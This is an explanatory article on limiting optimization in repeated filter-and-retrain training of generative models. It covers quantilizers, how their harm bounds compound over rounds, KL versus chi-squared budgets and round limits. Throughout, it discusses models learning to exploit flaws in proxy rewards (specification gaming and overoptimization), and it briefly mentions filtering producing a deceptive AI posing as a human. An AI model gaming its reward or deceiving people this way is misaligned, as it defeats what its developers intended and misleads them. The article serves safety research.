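# Keeping repeated filter-and-retrain training mild: KL penalties, data mixing, round limits and early stopping

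## What repeated filtering and retraining does, and what one selection step guarantees

A generative model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, assigns a probability to every output it could produce for a given prompt. Developers can improve such a model without new human-written examples by drawing many outputs from it, scoring each one automatically, discarding the low scorers and training the model on the rest. The improved model then generates the outputs for another round. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) covers this procedure as iterative rejection sampling. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) call its basic step "a standard method for training LLM agents", which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps.

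The score is the weak point of filtering because designers usually cannot compute how good an output is. They filter instead by a proxy reward, which only approximates what they want, and some outputs earn a high proxy reward without doing what the designers intended. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and got its best score by circling over a single boost without completing the race.

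One round of filtering can move only a limited amount of probability towards the outputs it favours, and a short theorem quantifies this limit. The limit weakens with each further round. A filter-and-retrain loop stays mild if it raises the reward without making any output vastly more likely than it was under the original model. Repetition alone does not ensure this, so the loop needs an additional control.

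### The loop

The designer starts from a base model, p₀, and runs these steps for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

1. Sample many outputs from the current model pₜ for each prompt.
2. Score every output x with the proxy reward r(x).
3. Keep the highest-scoring share q of the outputs, for example the top 10%, or the best one in each batch of K.
4. Fine-tune the current model on the kept outputs, which gives pₜ₊₁.
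5. Return to step 1 with pₜ₊₁, or stop.

Fine-tuning raises the log-probability of the outputs the filter kept. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the best fit is the distribution those outputs came from. If training reaches this fit exactly, each round replaces the model's output distribution with its filtered version.

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) published nearly this loop in *RAFT*. For each prompt, they sample K responses and keep the one that a reward model ranks highest. They then fine-tune on the winners and repeat "until the reward converges". They describe the loop as approximating a model that, for each prompt, gives probability 1 to the response with the highest reward. Their stated goal is to maximize reward, and a penalty for moving away from the initial model is optional.

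More recent versions often replace the reward model with automatic checks. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), a paper on language agents that act in continuous time, samples four attempts per training scenario in each round. It keeps the attempts that pass every check, such as giving a correct answer and limiting speech before the final reply, and continues training on them.

### One step: the quantilizer

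Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to a system that always takes the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted base distribution by score and picks at random from the top share q. Taylor's example of a trusted distribution was the actions a human might take, weighted by their likelihood. For a language model, p₀ can serve as the trusted distribution.

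Carey writes the definition out in full. Find the reward threshold that separates the top share q of the base distribution from the rest. Each output above the threshold gets probability p₀(x)/q, each output below it gets zero, and an output exactly on the threshold takes whatever probability remains. If Q is the resulting distribution and c(x) is any cost that never falls below zero, the guarantee takes two lines:

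Q(x) ≤ p₀(x)/q for every output x

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(x)·c(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p₀(x)·c(x) = E_p₀[c]/q

The first line holds because the filter keeps outputs with total probability q and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, which multiplies each by at most 1/q. The second line applies the first to every term of the sum. A quantilizer at q = 0.1 therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of its base distribution, and one at q = 0.01 has at most 100 times. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives these figures. Picking the best of K samples obeys the same rule with K in place of 1/q, since an output can be picked only if it is among the K draws, which has probability at most K·p₀(x). The selection factor k is the most by which one round can multiply an output's probability.

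Under exact training, the first round of the loop is a quantilizer, with the selection built into the model's weights. Its guarantee is useful only if the base distribution is already safe enough. A top-10% quantilizer produces harmful outputs at most ten times as often as the base model, so a base rate of one in a million rises to at most one in 100,000, but a base rate of 5% could rise to as much as 50%.

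The designer doesn't have to specify or estimate the cost, or even have thought of it, because the ranking doesn't use it and the inequality holds for every non-negative c. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, which extends the idea to multi-step decisions, states the assumption compactly as an unknown, non-negative cost whose average under the reference distribution is at most 1.

The sign of the cost matters because some outputs might have hidden benefits, and a filter that discards them does damage that the inequality doesn't account for. Carey shows that if no output's hidden benefit exceeds b, the guarantee still holds with an added penalty of (1/q − 1)·b, which is 9b for a top-10% filter. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, no quantilizer with q below 1 has a guarantee, and only direct imitation of the base distribution does.

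Taylor also proved that quantilizers collect the most proxy reward of any method that guarantees the same bound on hidden cost. If a method makes any output more than 1/q times as likely as it was before selection, the bound fails when all the hidden cost falls on that output. Within that limit, a quantilizer does best because it raises the probability of the top-scoring outputs as far as allowed and drops the rest.

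Carey tested how well this holds in actual training. In three simulated tasks, Carey trained neural networks to imitate the top-scoring share of recorded human play, which amounts to one round of the loop with people as the base model. A reinforcement learner free to maximize the proxy reward scored high on it in every task but did badly by the true measure, and the quantilizers beat it each time. On a hopping-robot task, a quantilizer at q = 0.01 was also substantially better than a network that imitated all the human play, though it had only about 38 of the 3,835 recorded runs to learn from. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, including on video pinball, the only one of the three tasks where the theorem applies. Carey points out two sources of error, which are that the networks learn from a sample of the base distribution and that they only approximate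 the quantilizer. Both recur in every round of a filter-and-retrain loop.

### What a second round does to the guarantee

The theorem compares a quantilizer with the distribution it selects from. In the first round, that distribution is the trusted base model. In the second, it is p₁, which nobody has vetted, and the new factor of 1/q multiplies the one from the first round.

Take a harmful output that the base model produces once in a million samples, and suppose that the proxy reward ranks it above everything else. A top-10% filter keeps every copy of it while discarding nine tenths of all outputs, so its share grows tenfold per round:

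| Model | Probability of the harmful output | Expected copies in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 |
| After round 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 |
| After round 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| After round 3 | 10⁻³ | 10 |
| After round 4 | 10⁻² | 100 |
| After round 5 | 10⁻¹ | 1,000 |
| After round 6 | 1 | 10,000 |

After round five, the harmful output makes up a tenth of what the model produces. That tenth is the top 10%, so round six keeps nothing else. Every round meets its guarantee, since each model is at most ten times as likely as its predecessor to produce the output. But the factors multiply, so six rounds can make the output up to a million times as likely, which is enough to turn a one-in-a-million output into a certainty.

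The early rounds look harmless. A person who reads 10,000 outputs of the base model has about a 1% chance of seeing the harmful one, and after round one the chance is still only about 10%. Average quality also gives little early warning. If the harm from one such output is 1,000 times the gain in ordinary quality from a round of filtering, the expected loss is a tenth of one round's gain after round two and ten times that gain after round four.

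Real loops draw finite samples, so the probability of the harmful output changes more erratically from round to round. Suppose each round draws 10,000 outputs and keeps 1,000. In about 99 runs out of 100, the harmful output does not appear in the first round, so the training set does not contain it. In the remaining run, one copy appears, passes the filter and makes up a thousandth of the training data, so its probability rises a thousandfold. The theorem now holds only for the average probability over all runs, which is still 10⁻⁵. In the unlucky run, a model that reproduced its training data exactly would produce only the harmful output after round four. Language models also generalize between similar outputs, so the "output" here is better read as a family of outputs that exploit the same flaw in the reward. A first appearance is more likely for a family than for a single output.

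The effect of repeated rounds also depends on the kind of filter. A ranking filter discards 90% of the outputs in every round, however good they have become. A pass/fail check like those in *Never Stop Thinking* discards only failures, and under exact training none remain after the first round, so later rounds change nothing. The total factor by which training multiplies a passing output's probability therefore stops at one over the base model's pass rate. This limit is small on an easy prompt, but it is a million on a prompt where the base model passes once in a million attempts.

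Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, made this point early on about a related scheme that quantilizes over question-answering systems. Each new choice draws on two systems from the previous stage, one as the trusted distribution and the other as the scoring rule. Demski noted that quantilizing once bounds the risk, but repeating it weakens the bound until none remains. Demski also worried that the scheme could drift, because a poor scoring rule picked at random at one stage leads to a poor choice at the next, and nothing in the scheme corrects the error. The hope was that each stage would improve on the last by enough to offset the growing risk, but Demski had no argument that it would. With a top-10% filter, each round would have to make its model ten times safer to keep the bound from getting worse.

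Retraining without selection changes the model much less. If the filter keeps everything, q and the factor are both 1, and exact training leaves the model unchanged. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found roughly that in practice. They gave language models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, and trained each generation on unfiltered output from the one before. The traits mostly held steady or faded. In the experiments with synthetic documents, 12 of 270 trials showed amplification, which they defined as a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

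The result changed when Roe and colleagues switched to direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model to favour one set of responses over another. They always marked the latest model's responses as better, and traits grew stronger from cycle to cycle, in some runs to an extreme. Most of this growth disappeared when every cycle restarted from the initial model's weights, so it depended on carrying the weights over between cycles as well as on the preference.

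### Where the loop ends up

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the long-run behaviour of a loop that trains only on its own selected outputs. They had image generators in mind. Midjourney offers four images for a request, the user picks one to enlarge, and the enlarged images end up in datasets that can train later models. In their model of this process, a user looks at K samples and picks sample x with probability proportional to w(x) = e^r(x), so better images win more often without winning every time. Under exact training the next model is

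pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · H(x)

where H(x) is the average, over K − 1 rival samples from pₜ, of K·w(x) divided by the summed weights of x and its rivals. That fraction is below 1 before the multiplication by K, so H(x) stays below K. The softer choice rule thus has the same selection factor as picking the best of K. For very large K, H(x) becomes w(x) divided by the average weight, and t rounds give the same model as one round of reward maximization with a distance penalty of strength 1/t.

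Ferbach and colleagues then prove that the average weight rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(w)/w\*

where Var(w) is the variance of the weight under the current model and w\* is the weight at the highest reward level the base model reaches. Consider a model that produces outputs of weight 1 and weight 3 equally often, so that the average is 2 and the variance is 1. With K = 2 the formula promises a gain of at least 1/6; direct calculation gives 1/4. What drives the loop is the spread of rewards among the model's own outputs. As long as some outputs score better than others, the average goes up, and the loop can come to rest only when every output has the same reward.

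Ferbach and colleagues show that the average weight converges to w\* and the variance to zero. If the base model gives the top reward level any positive probability, the loop converges to the base model restricted to that level, so the probability of all lower-reward outputs goes to zero. They measure convergence by KL divergence, the average log-probability ratio between two distributions. Here it equals minus the log of the current model's probability of the top level. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their relative proportions from p₀, because H depends on an output only through its reward.

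The base model limits where the loop can go only by excluding outputs it can never produce. The probability of the highest reward level affects how long the loop takes to converge, but not where it converges. This limit is weak for a language model, because the usual way of turning its scores into probabilities gives every possible string a probability above zero. Unless the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely words, the "highest reward the base model reaches" is the highest reward of any string, including strings too unlikely to appear in ordinary use.

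Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the collapse with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally large classes. They trained an image generator on its 50,000 training images, then generated 50,000 new images per round and kept 2,500. The reward was a classifier's probability that the image shows an airplane. Over ten retrainings, airplanes displaced the other nine classes and the average reward rose steadily. Because airplanes were common from the start, the experiment confirms the concentration but doesn't test it for outputs that start out as rare as one in a million, where the evidence is the theorem.

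In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its top predicted class. Although this reward was not designed to favour any class, the class proportions drifted further apart with each round because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Precision, a standard measure of how realistic individual images are, rose in both experiments, so someone judging the images one at a time would have seen improvement.

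Later work relaxed the assumption of a single fixed reward. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let users' tastes shift towards what the model shows them. Without reference data in the mix, the loop then has several possible end states, each with a single surviving output, and an early advantage determines which output survives. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, allow for raters who disagree and choose noisily. The loop still converges to the outputs with the highest average appeal, but the end state is unstable under bounded errors in the reward. For example, if the top two outputs have nearly equal rewards, an error slightly larger than the difference swaps their order and moves all the end state's probability from one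 to the other.

This is a problem when the reward is a proxy, because the end state depends entirely on how the proxy ranks the highest-scoring outputs. True quality can also start to fall well before then. Let v(x) be the true quality of an output x, and let w be its selection weight. In the large-K version of the update, one round changes average true quality by Cov(v, w)/E[w]. The same formula applied to w itself gives Var(w)/E[w], which is never negative. The average weight therefore cannot fall, while true quality rises only as long as it covaries positively with the weight among the outputs the current model still produces. This may well hold in early rounds, because filtering removes plainly bad outputs. Once the remaining outputs differ mainly in how well they exploit the proxy's errors, the covariance can turn negative. True quality then falls while the proxy keeps rising, which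 is called overoptimization.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, found the same kind of covariance term when they modelled some of the selectors as malicious. If the malicious users' preferences correlate positively with those of genuine users, the loop still converges to what genuine users want. If the correlation is negative, it may not, and the reward to genuine users can oscillate away from its maximum.

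## Choosing how far the model may move, and how to measure it

Each round of top-10% filtering can make a rare harm ten times as likely. How large a rise is acceptable depends on what the model is for, so the designer has to settle that before training starts. The most direct way to write the decision down is a ratio bound, a number M such that

π(x) ≤ M · p₀(x) for every prompt and every output x

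where π is the model at the end of the loop. Adding up the inequality over all the outputs the designer considers intolerable shows that their total probability can also grow by at most a factor of M.

### Setting the budget

Let b be the rate at which the base model produces intolerable outputs, and a the highest rate the designer will accept from the trained model. The permitted M is a/b.

Suppose a company will use the trained model for a job that takes 10,000 outputs, and accepts a 10% chance that at least one is intolerable. That puts a at about 10⁻⁵. To estimate b, the company checks 3 million outputs of the base model on the prompts it expects to use and finds nothing intolerable. If the true rate were one in a million, there would be only a 5% chance of finding none, so the company can take 10⁻⁶ as a 95% upper limit on b. Dividing a by this limit gives M = 10, and one round of top-10%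 filtering uses up all of it.

A larger budget needs more evidence. A clean sample of n outputs supports an M of about a·n/3, so M = 100 would take 30 million outputs. With only 30,000, M would be 0.1, which no model can satisfy because its probabilities must add up to 1. If M is below 1, the company hasn't yet shown that even the base model is acceptable, and it should not select at all.

The calculation also assumes that the checks catch every intolerable output. If they miss half, the same clean sample only shows that b is below 2 in a million, and M falls to 5. If there are several kinds of harm, each has its own a and b, and M is the smallest a/b. For example, a company that could tolerate a tenfold rise in rude replies but only a doubling of dangerous medical advice has M = 2.

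*Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, objects to quantilizers on the grounds that nobody has a general method for estimating the expected error or choosing the acceptable risk. Without one, a designer can keep adjusting the risk level in a way that seems to improve performance "until (possibly sudden) failure". The budget calculation answers this objection only for harms that someone can recognise and count. The quantilizer's bound on expected harm also covers unforeseen harms, but for those the bound is a multiple of an unknown number.

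### Ratio, chi-squared and KL

Developers usually measure an average rather than the largest ratio, partly because finding the largest would mean searching all possible outputs. If w(x) = π(x)/p₀(x) is the factor by which training has changed an output's probability, then KL divergence is the average of ln w over the trained model's outputs. Chi-squared divergence, another common measure, is the average of w over the same outputs, minus 1.

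For a top-10% quantilizer, w equals 10 on everything it can produce, so its largest ratio is 10, its chi-squared divergence is 9 and its KL divergence is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Although these values all describe the same quantilizer, limits set at them differ greatly in how strictly they constrain rare events.

To see this, take a harmful event that has probability ε under the base model and p under the trained one. The cheapest way to reach p, by either average measure, is to scale up everything inside the event by one factor and scale down everything outside it by another. The limits then reduce to conditions on p and ε:

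- Ratio: p ≤ 10ε
- Chi-squared: (p − ε)² / (ε(1 − ε)) ≤ 9, so p ≤ ε + 3√(ε(1 − ε))
- KL: p·ln(p/ε) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ≤ ln 10

The first two can be solved by hand and the KL condition numerically. The table gives the highest probability that each limit allows.

| Base probability of the event | Ratio at most 10 | Chi-squared at most 9 | KL at most 2.3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.43 |
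| 10⁻⁶ | 0.00001 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.00000001 | 0.00009 | 0.13 |

Under the KL limit, the trained model could produce the one-in-a-million event in a fifth of its outputs and behave like the base model the rest of the time. If the event were a thousand times rarer under the base model, the limit would still allow it in 13% of outputs. This is because KL averages the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become. An output that has become a million times likelier counts as only 13.8 in that average, but as a million in the average used for chi-squared.

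A KL limit could in principle hold the one-in-a-million event to 10⁻⁵, but it would have to be about 0.000014 nats, and a filter that obeyed it could discard only the worst 14 outputs in a million. So we can learn very little about rare events from a KL budget alone. A model at 2.3 nats may be safe, as the quantilizer is if its base model is safe enough, but a KL of 2.3 nats doesn't show that it is.

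Chi-squared sits in between, and it has a use of its own, which is to limit how much the proxy reward's errors can grow. Let e(x) be the proxy's error on output x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π|e| = E_p₀[w·|e|] ≤ √(1 + χ²) · √(E_p₀[e²])

At a chi-squared divergence of 9, the average error under the trained model is at most √10, or about 3.2, times the root-mean-square error under the base model. KL gives no such bound. Suppose the proxy is wrong by 10 points on an event that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base model, and right elsewhere. Its root-mean-square error under the base model is then 0.01. The KL limit allows the trained model to produce that event with probability 0.20, which would make the average error 2 points, or 200 times the base model's root-mean-square error.

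Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build a training method on this property. They add a chi-squared penalty to the usual KL penalty and show that the best model under the combined penalty has a ratio of at most about 1 + R/β, where R is the range of the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With the KL penalty alone, the ratio can reach about exp(R/β). For R/β = 10, these limits are roughly 11 with the combined penalty and 22,000 with KL alone.

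Their example is a prompt with a decent response worth ½, which the base model gives half the time, and two rare responses, which it gives with probability 1/(2n) each. One rare response is worth 1, and all other responses are worth 0. The designer has n comparisons between pairs of responses. About 14% of the time, neither rare response appears in any of them, so the fitted reward may rank the two in the wrong order. If it does, and n = 1,000 and β = 0.072, the calculated rate at which the KL-penalized model gives the worthless rare response is 50%, compared with 0.05% for the base model. The combined penalty at the same strength limits the rate to about 0.4%.

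Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, arrive at chi-squared from a different starting point. They assume only that the proxy and the true reward have some correlation ρ across the base model's behaviour, and prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²))

with both gains measured in standard deviations under the base model. If the proxy scores follow a normal distribution, a top-10% quantilizer has a proxy gain of 1.75. Putting that and χ² = 9 into the formula, the guaranteed true gain is positive only if ρ is above about 0.81. At ρ = 0.9 it is half a standard deviation. This is a worst case, and a typical proxy with a lower correlation would still help. But it gives designers a second thing to check, because an M that keeps harm acceptable can still be too large for the quality of the reward.

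Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that some of this loss is unavoidable. Let C be one plus the chi-squared divergence between the target behaviour and the base model. When C is at least 16, any method that picks responses using an imperfect reward model will, in some cases, fall short of the target by at least ¼·√C times the reward model's root-mean-square error. In their tests on a set of grade-school mathematics problems, picking the best of N samples first raised accuracy and then lowered it as N grew, while the reward model's score stayed high. Accuracy levelled off instead when they used a sampling method with a chi-squared penalty.

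It is less clear how much the chi-squared penalty helps in training. Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents with each kind of penalty in five settings, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a language model is trained to score well on a reward model fitted to people's preferences. In the RLHF setting, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The base model scored 16.37 on it. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the KL penalty gave 16.81 and with the chi-squared penalty 16.94. The gap between the two penalties is smaller than the spread between the KL runs. In the other settings chi-squared usually did better, but KL did better in some of the comparisons. The results for each penalty also use the best of several strengths, chosen using the true reward, which designers don't normally have. None of the experiments measured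 how often a one-in-a-million harm occurred, and the ratio remains the measure to use for that question.

### What the limit has to cover

A language model has a separate output distribution for every prompt, so each of these measures also has a separate value for every prompt. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) distinguish the KL divergence on one prompt from its average over prompts, and note that in practice training can only optimize an average.

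A small average KL divergence can hide a large change on a single prompt. An average of 0.01 nats over 1,000 equally common prompts looks negligible, but if the model hasn't changed on 999 of them, the divergence on the remaining prompt is 10 nats. That is enough to make an output certain when the base model gave it one time in 22,000. Averaging the largest ratio over prompts has the same defect, since an average of 10 could come from 999 prompts with a ratio of 1 and one with a ratio of about 9,000. The bound M therefore has to hold on each prompt separately.

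Suppose the designer pools the outputs for all prompts and keeps the top 10%. On a hard prompt, perhaps only one output in 1,000 scores high enough to be kept. The model learns what to say given the prompt, so on that prompt the kept output can become 1,000 times more likely, even though the filter kept 10% of the data overall. Ranking the outputs within each prompt avoids this.

Similar trouble arises when a model acts over many steps. A ratio of 1.01 on each of 1,000 steps can compound to about 21,000. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from simulated diabetes patients, where the proxy reward puts weight on saving insulin. The trained agent gave only slightly less insulin than the base agent at each decision, but the patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost every penalty on individual action choices fails to guarantee an improvement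 in true reward over long tasks. They instead compare how often the two agents reach each situation. For a chatbot that gives one reply to one prompt, this is equivalent to comparing action choices.

The limit also has to apply to the whole unit of output that causes harm. If harm requires three separate outputs that are innocuous alone, letting each become up to 10 times likelier allows the combination to become up to 1,000 times likelier. A designer worried about such combinations has to define b and M over whole sessions or projects.

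### The most reward a ratio bound allows

Once M is fixed, the designer will want as much proxy reward as it allows. By Taylor's optimality result, a single quantilizer step with q = 1/M already collects the maximum, and the proof is short. Let Q be the quantilizer, τ the reward at its threshold, and π any other model that satisfies π(x) ≤ p₀(x)/q. Then

Σ (Q(x) − π(x)) · (r(x) − τ) ≥ 0

because no term of the sum is negative. Above the threshold, Q is at the ceiling, so Q(x) − π(x) is at least zero and so is r(x) − τ. Below the threshold, Q is zero, so neither factor is positive and their product can't be negative. On the threshold itself the second factor vanishes. Since Q and π both add up to 1, the terms with τ cancel, which leaves

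Σ Q(x)·r(x) ≥ Σ π(x)·r(x)

Under exact training and a fixed reward, any combination of penalties, data mixing and early stopping that ends within M = 10 therefore achieves at most the reward of a single top-10% filter on the base model. Repeated rounds may still be worth running, because later rounds sample from a model that already scores well, so high-reward outputs take fewer samples to find. The designer can also correct the reward between rounds.

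Which method looks best depends on the measure of distance. Picking the best of 10 samples has the same ratio bound as a top-10% quantilizer, so neither can make a rare harm more than 10 times as likely as it is under the base model. The quantilizer's output beats a fresh base-model output on the proxy 95% of the time, while Beirami and colleagues show that the best of n samples wins at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 91% for 10 samples. But they also show that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for 10 samples, compared with 2.3 for the quantilizer. A quantilizer limited to 1.4 nats could keep only the top 25% and would win 88% of the time. The best of 10 therefore looks better on a chart of win rate against KL, the usual way to compare such methods, even though the quantilizer wins more often when both have the same limit on rare harms.

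### Whether the base model deserves the trust

Everything so far is measured relative to p₀, and critics of quantilizers have mostly questioned p₀ itself. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a language model trained on human text and prompted to describe how a good person would do a task. The model might instead produce a person who only believes they are good. If the designer draws many samples and keeps the best, the model might produce a deceptive AI posing as a capable human. One commenter thought the loss of safety from filtering mattered less than the chance that the training distribution wasn't safe to begin with. RyanCarey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, adds that prompting is itself a severe selection. A prompted model is like a quantilizer over human text with q equal to the chance that a human would have written that prompt, so any guarantee relative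 to ordinary human writing is very weak.

The same commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than a maximizer when the base distribution is in fact safe and the task needs little filtering, not to make a generative model safer. For a filter-and-retrain loop, RyanCarey's point is a reason to define p₀ as the prompted model and to measure b there. The guarantee then doesn't refer to human writing. If the prompted model is unsafe at a rate the checks can detect, b is large and the budget falls below 1. The objection still applies to harms that the checks can't recognise or that are too rare to show up in the sample.

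The inequality needs the average hidden cost under the base model to be finite, but single outputs can have arbitrarily high costs if they are rare enough. Another comment on the post therefore overstates the problem when it says the guarantee disappears if the hidden cost of an action is unbounded. If the average were infinite, the bound would place no limit on cost, but sampling from the base model would be unacceptable too.

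Filtering on a bad proxy can do harm even when the base model is trustworthy. Suppose 0.1% of base outputs exploit a flaw in the reward and have a true value of −20, 10% are good outputs worth 2, and the rest are worth 1. The proxy ranks exploits first, then good outputs, then the rest. True value averages 1.08 under the base model and 1.78 after a top-10% filter, but −0.2 after a top-1% filter, because exploits then make up a tenth of the remaining outputs. Proxy reward keeps rising as the filter tightens, even after true value starts to fall, which is the problem *Embedded Agency* warns about.

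Without the good outputs, everything except the exploits is worth 1. The base model then averages 0.98, the top 10% averages 0.79 and the top 1% averages −1.1. Selecting for high reward now only concentrates the exploits, so every choice of q lowers the average. The ratio bound still limits the damage, but it can't create a benefit that the reward doesn't track. The only remedies are to fix the reward or not to select. A designer can tell the two cases apart by having people judge a sample of the base model's highest-scoring outputs before the first round.

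### What a tight limit costs

A ratio bound limits good outputs as much as bad ones. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes from this that a quantilizer gains little over the model it samples from, because whatever makes it more powerful also makes it more dangerous. The post adds that the gain from selection grows only with the logarithm of 1/q, while the number of samples grows with 1/q, so a bigger model might be a better use of the computing power. In the comments, one reader suggested training a student model on the filtered data, which is what fine-tuning in the loop does. The developer then generates the samples only during training, not for every answer.

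How much the limit reduces performance depends on the task. If ordinary outputs already do the job and the aim is to get better ones, a small budget is often enough. A quantilizer beats a fresh base output on the proxy 75% of the time at M = 2, 95% at M = 10 and 99.5% at M = 100. Raising M from 10 to 100 therefore adds 4.5 points but weakens the bound on harm tenfold. If the base model solves a problem only once in a million attempts, however, M = 10 allows at most one success in 100,000, whatever filter is used.

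Another commenter proposed getting around the limit by feeding the model's outputs back to it, so that its standard for good work rises over time. That is a filter-and-retrain loop, and it gains power by using up more of M. The post's author granted that gradual improvement might avoid a sudden switch to something unlike a human, but thought there could well be a continuous path from an average human to a very dangerous model.

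Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) are pessimistic about limited optimization in general. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they expect quantilizers to reduce an agent's performance significantly by restricting its planning and execution uniformly, so they don't expect the safeguard to be worth the loss. This is a forecast, and they say that most of the approaches they discuss alongside quantilizers are untested in frontier systems. The restriction also needn't be uniform, because the bound applies to each prompt separately. A designer can set M = 2 for medical questions and leave arithmetic unrestricted, provided the risky prompts are recognisable in advance.

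Their objection holds for rare successes that a reliable check can confirm, because a strict limit prevents real performance gains there. When the reward is a flawed proxy, unrestricted training can do worse than restricted training. In the RLHF experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the unrestricted model ended far below its starting point on the true reward, and both restricted models scored higher than it did.

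## Limiting the number of rounds

The simplest way to keep a loop within a ratio bound M is to fix the number of rounds before training starts. Each round of filtering uses up a known part of that bound, so the designer can calculate the limit from M and the kept share q without measuring the trained model. However, the calculation assumes exact training, and what developers call a round can change a model much more than one filtering step does.

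### How many rounds a budget allows

Suppose the base model has 1,000 equally likely outputs for some prompt. A top-10% filter keeps the best 100, and a model trained to match them exactly produces only those. The second round samples from these 100 and keeps the best 10, and the third keeps the best one. A single top-0.1% filter on the base model would have kept the same output.

The general argument works the same way. Suppose that after t rounds the model is the base model restricted to its top share qᵗ, so that every surviving output has probability p₀(x)/qᵗ. Keeping the top q of this model leaves outputs whose total probability under the base model is q · qᵗ, and rescaling gives each of them p₀(x)/qᵗ⁺¹. T rounds at kept share q therefore equal one quantilizer at qᵀ. Its selection factor is (1/q)ᵀ, which must not exceed M, so

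T ≤ ln M / ln(1/q)

rounded down to a whole number. For M = 1,000, the formula allows three rounds at 10%. At 50% it gives 9.97, so the designer can run nine rounds.

| Kept share per round | Rounds at M = 10 | Rounds at M = 100 | Rounds at M = 1,000 | Total factor at M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 6 | 9 | 512 |
| 25% | 1 | 3 | 4 | 256 |
| 10% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

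The kept share can change from round to round, as long as the factors multiply to no more than M. If M is 1,000, for example, nine rounds at 50% give a factor of 512, so a tenth round could keep as little as the top 51.2%.

A budget of 1,000 is large. By the calculation in the previous section, a designer who accepts one intolerable output in 100,000 would need about 300 million clean outputs from the base model to justify it. One more top-10% round would raise that to 3 billion. The upper bound on the penalty for discarding outputs with hidden benefits also compounds, from 9 times the largest hidden benefit after one top-10% filter to 999 times after three.

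Repeated filtering is equivalent to a single quantilizer only if every round ranks outputs by the same reward, but the bound holds even if the reward changes. A top-10% filter multiplies an output's probability by at most 10 whatever reward it uses, so three rounds with three different rewards multiply it by at most 1,000. The designer can therefore correct the reward between rounds without recalculating the bound. If the filter uses a fixed pass mark instead of a ranking, any number of rounds multiplies an output's probability on a given prompt by at most one over the base model's pass rate on that prompt.

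A similar rule covers loops that keep the best of K samples. Let F(x) be the chance that a base-model output scores no higher than x. The best of K samples then scores no higher than x with probability F(x)ᴷ, and a second round raises that probability to the power K again. T rounds are therefore equivalent to picking the best of Kᵀ samples once. Five rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to best-of-1,024, which is just over a budget of 1,000, so the designer would have to stop after four rounds.

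Beirami and colleagues proved a bound that limits the KL divergence of best-of-1,024 to 5.9 nats. They also show that if no output has a base probability above δ, the bound exceeds the true value by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 1,024, this guarantees an error below 0.01 nats only if δ is below about five in a billion. Long answers often meet that condition. When a prompt has a few likely answers, the true divergence can be much lower than the bound, so a low KL there does not show that the loop's selection was mild.

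### What the extra rounds buy

Several mild rounds need fewer samples than one strict selection, which is their main advantage. Keeping the top 0.1% takes about 1,000 samples for each example kept. Keeping the top 10% takes 10, so three rounds that each build a training set of the same size take 30 samples per example in the final set. For a set of 5,000 examples, that is 150,000 samples instead of 5 million, but it requires three training runs.

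The repeated loop needs T/q samples per final example, and the single step needs (1/q)ᵀ. Ignoring rounding, the repeated loop needs the fewest samples for a given M when the filter keeps about 37% of the outputs, but the gain over other shares is small. At M = 1,000, the minimum is about 19 samples, compared with 20 when the filter keeps 50% and 30 when it keeps 10%. Keeping 10% therefore takes 11 more samples per example than the minimum but saves about four training runs.

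In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) built a training method on this equivalence. They give a second reason for small steps: a large N makes training more sensitive to errors in estimating how an output ranks. In a test on news summaries, they trained one set of models directly towards best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16. They trained another set by repeating best-of-2 or best-of-4, updating the model they sampled from every 1,000 training steps. Reward levelled off in the direct runs, soonest for the smallest N, but kept rising in the repeated runs. Both kinds of run followed essentially the same curve when reward was plotted against KL divergence from the original model. Repetition therefore took less computation to move along the trade-off between reward and distance, but did not improve the trade-off.

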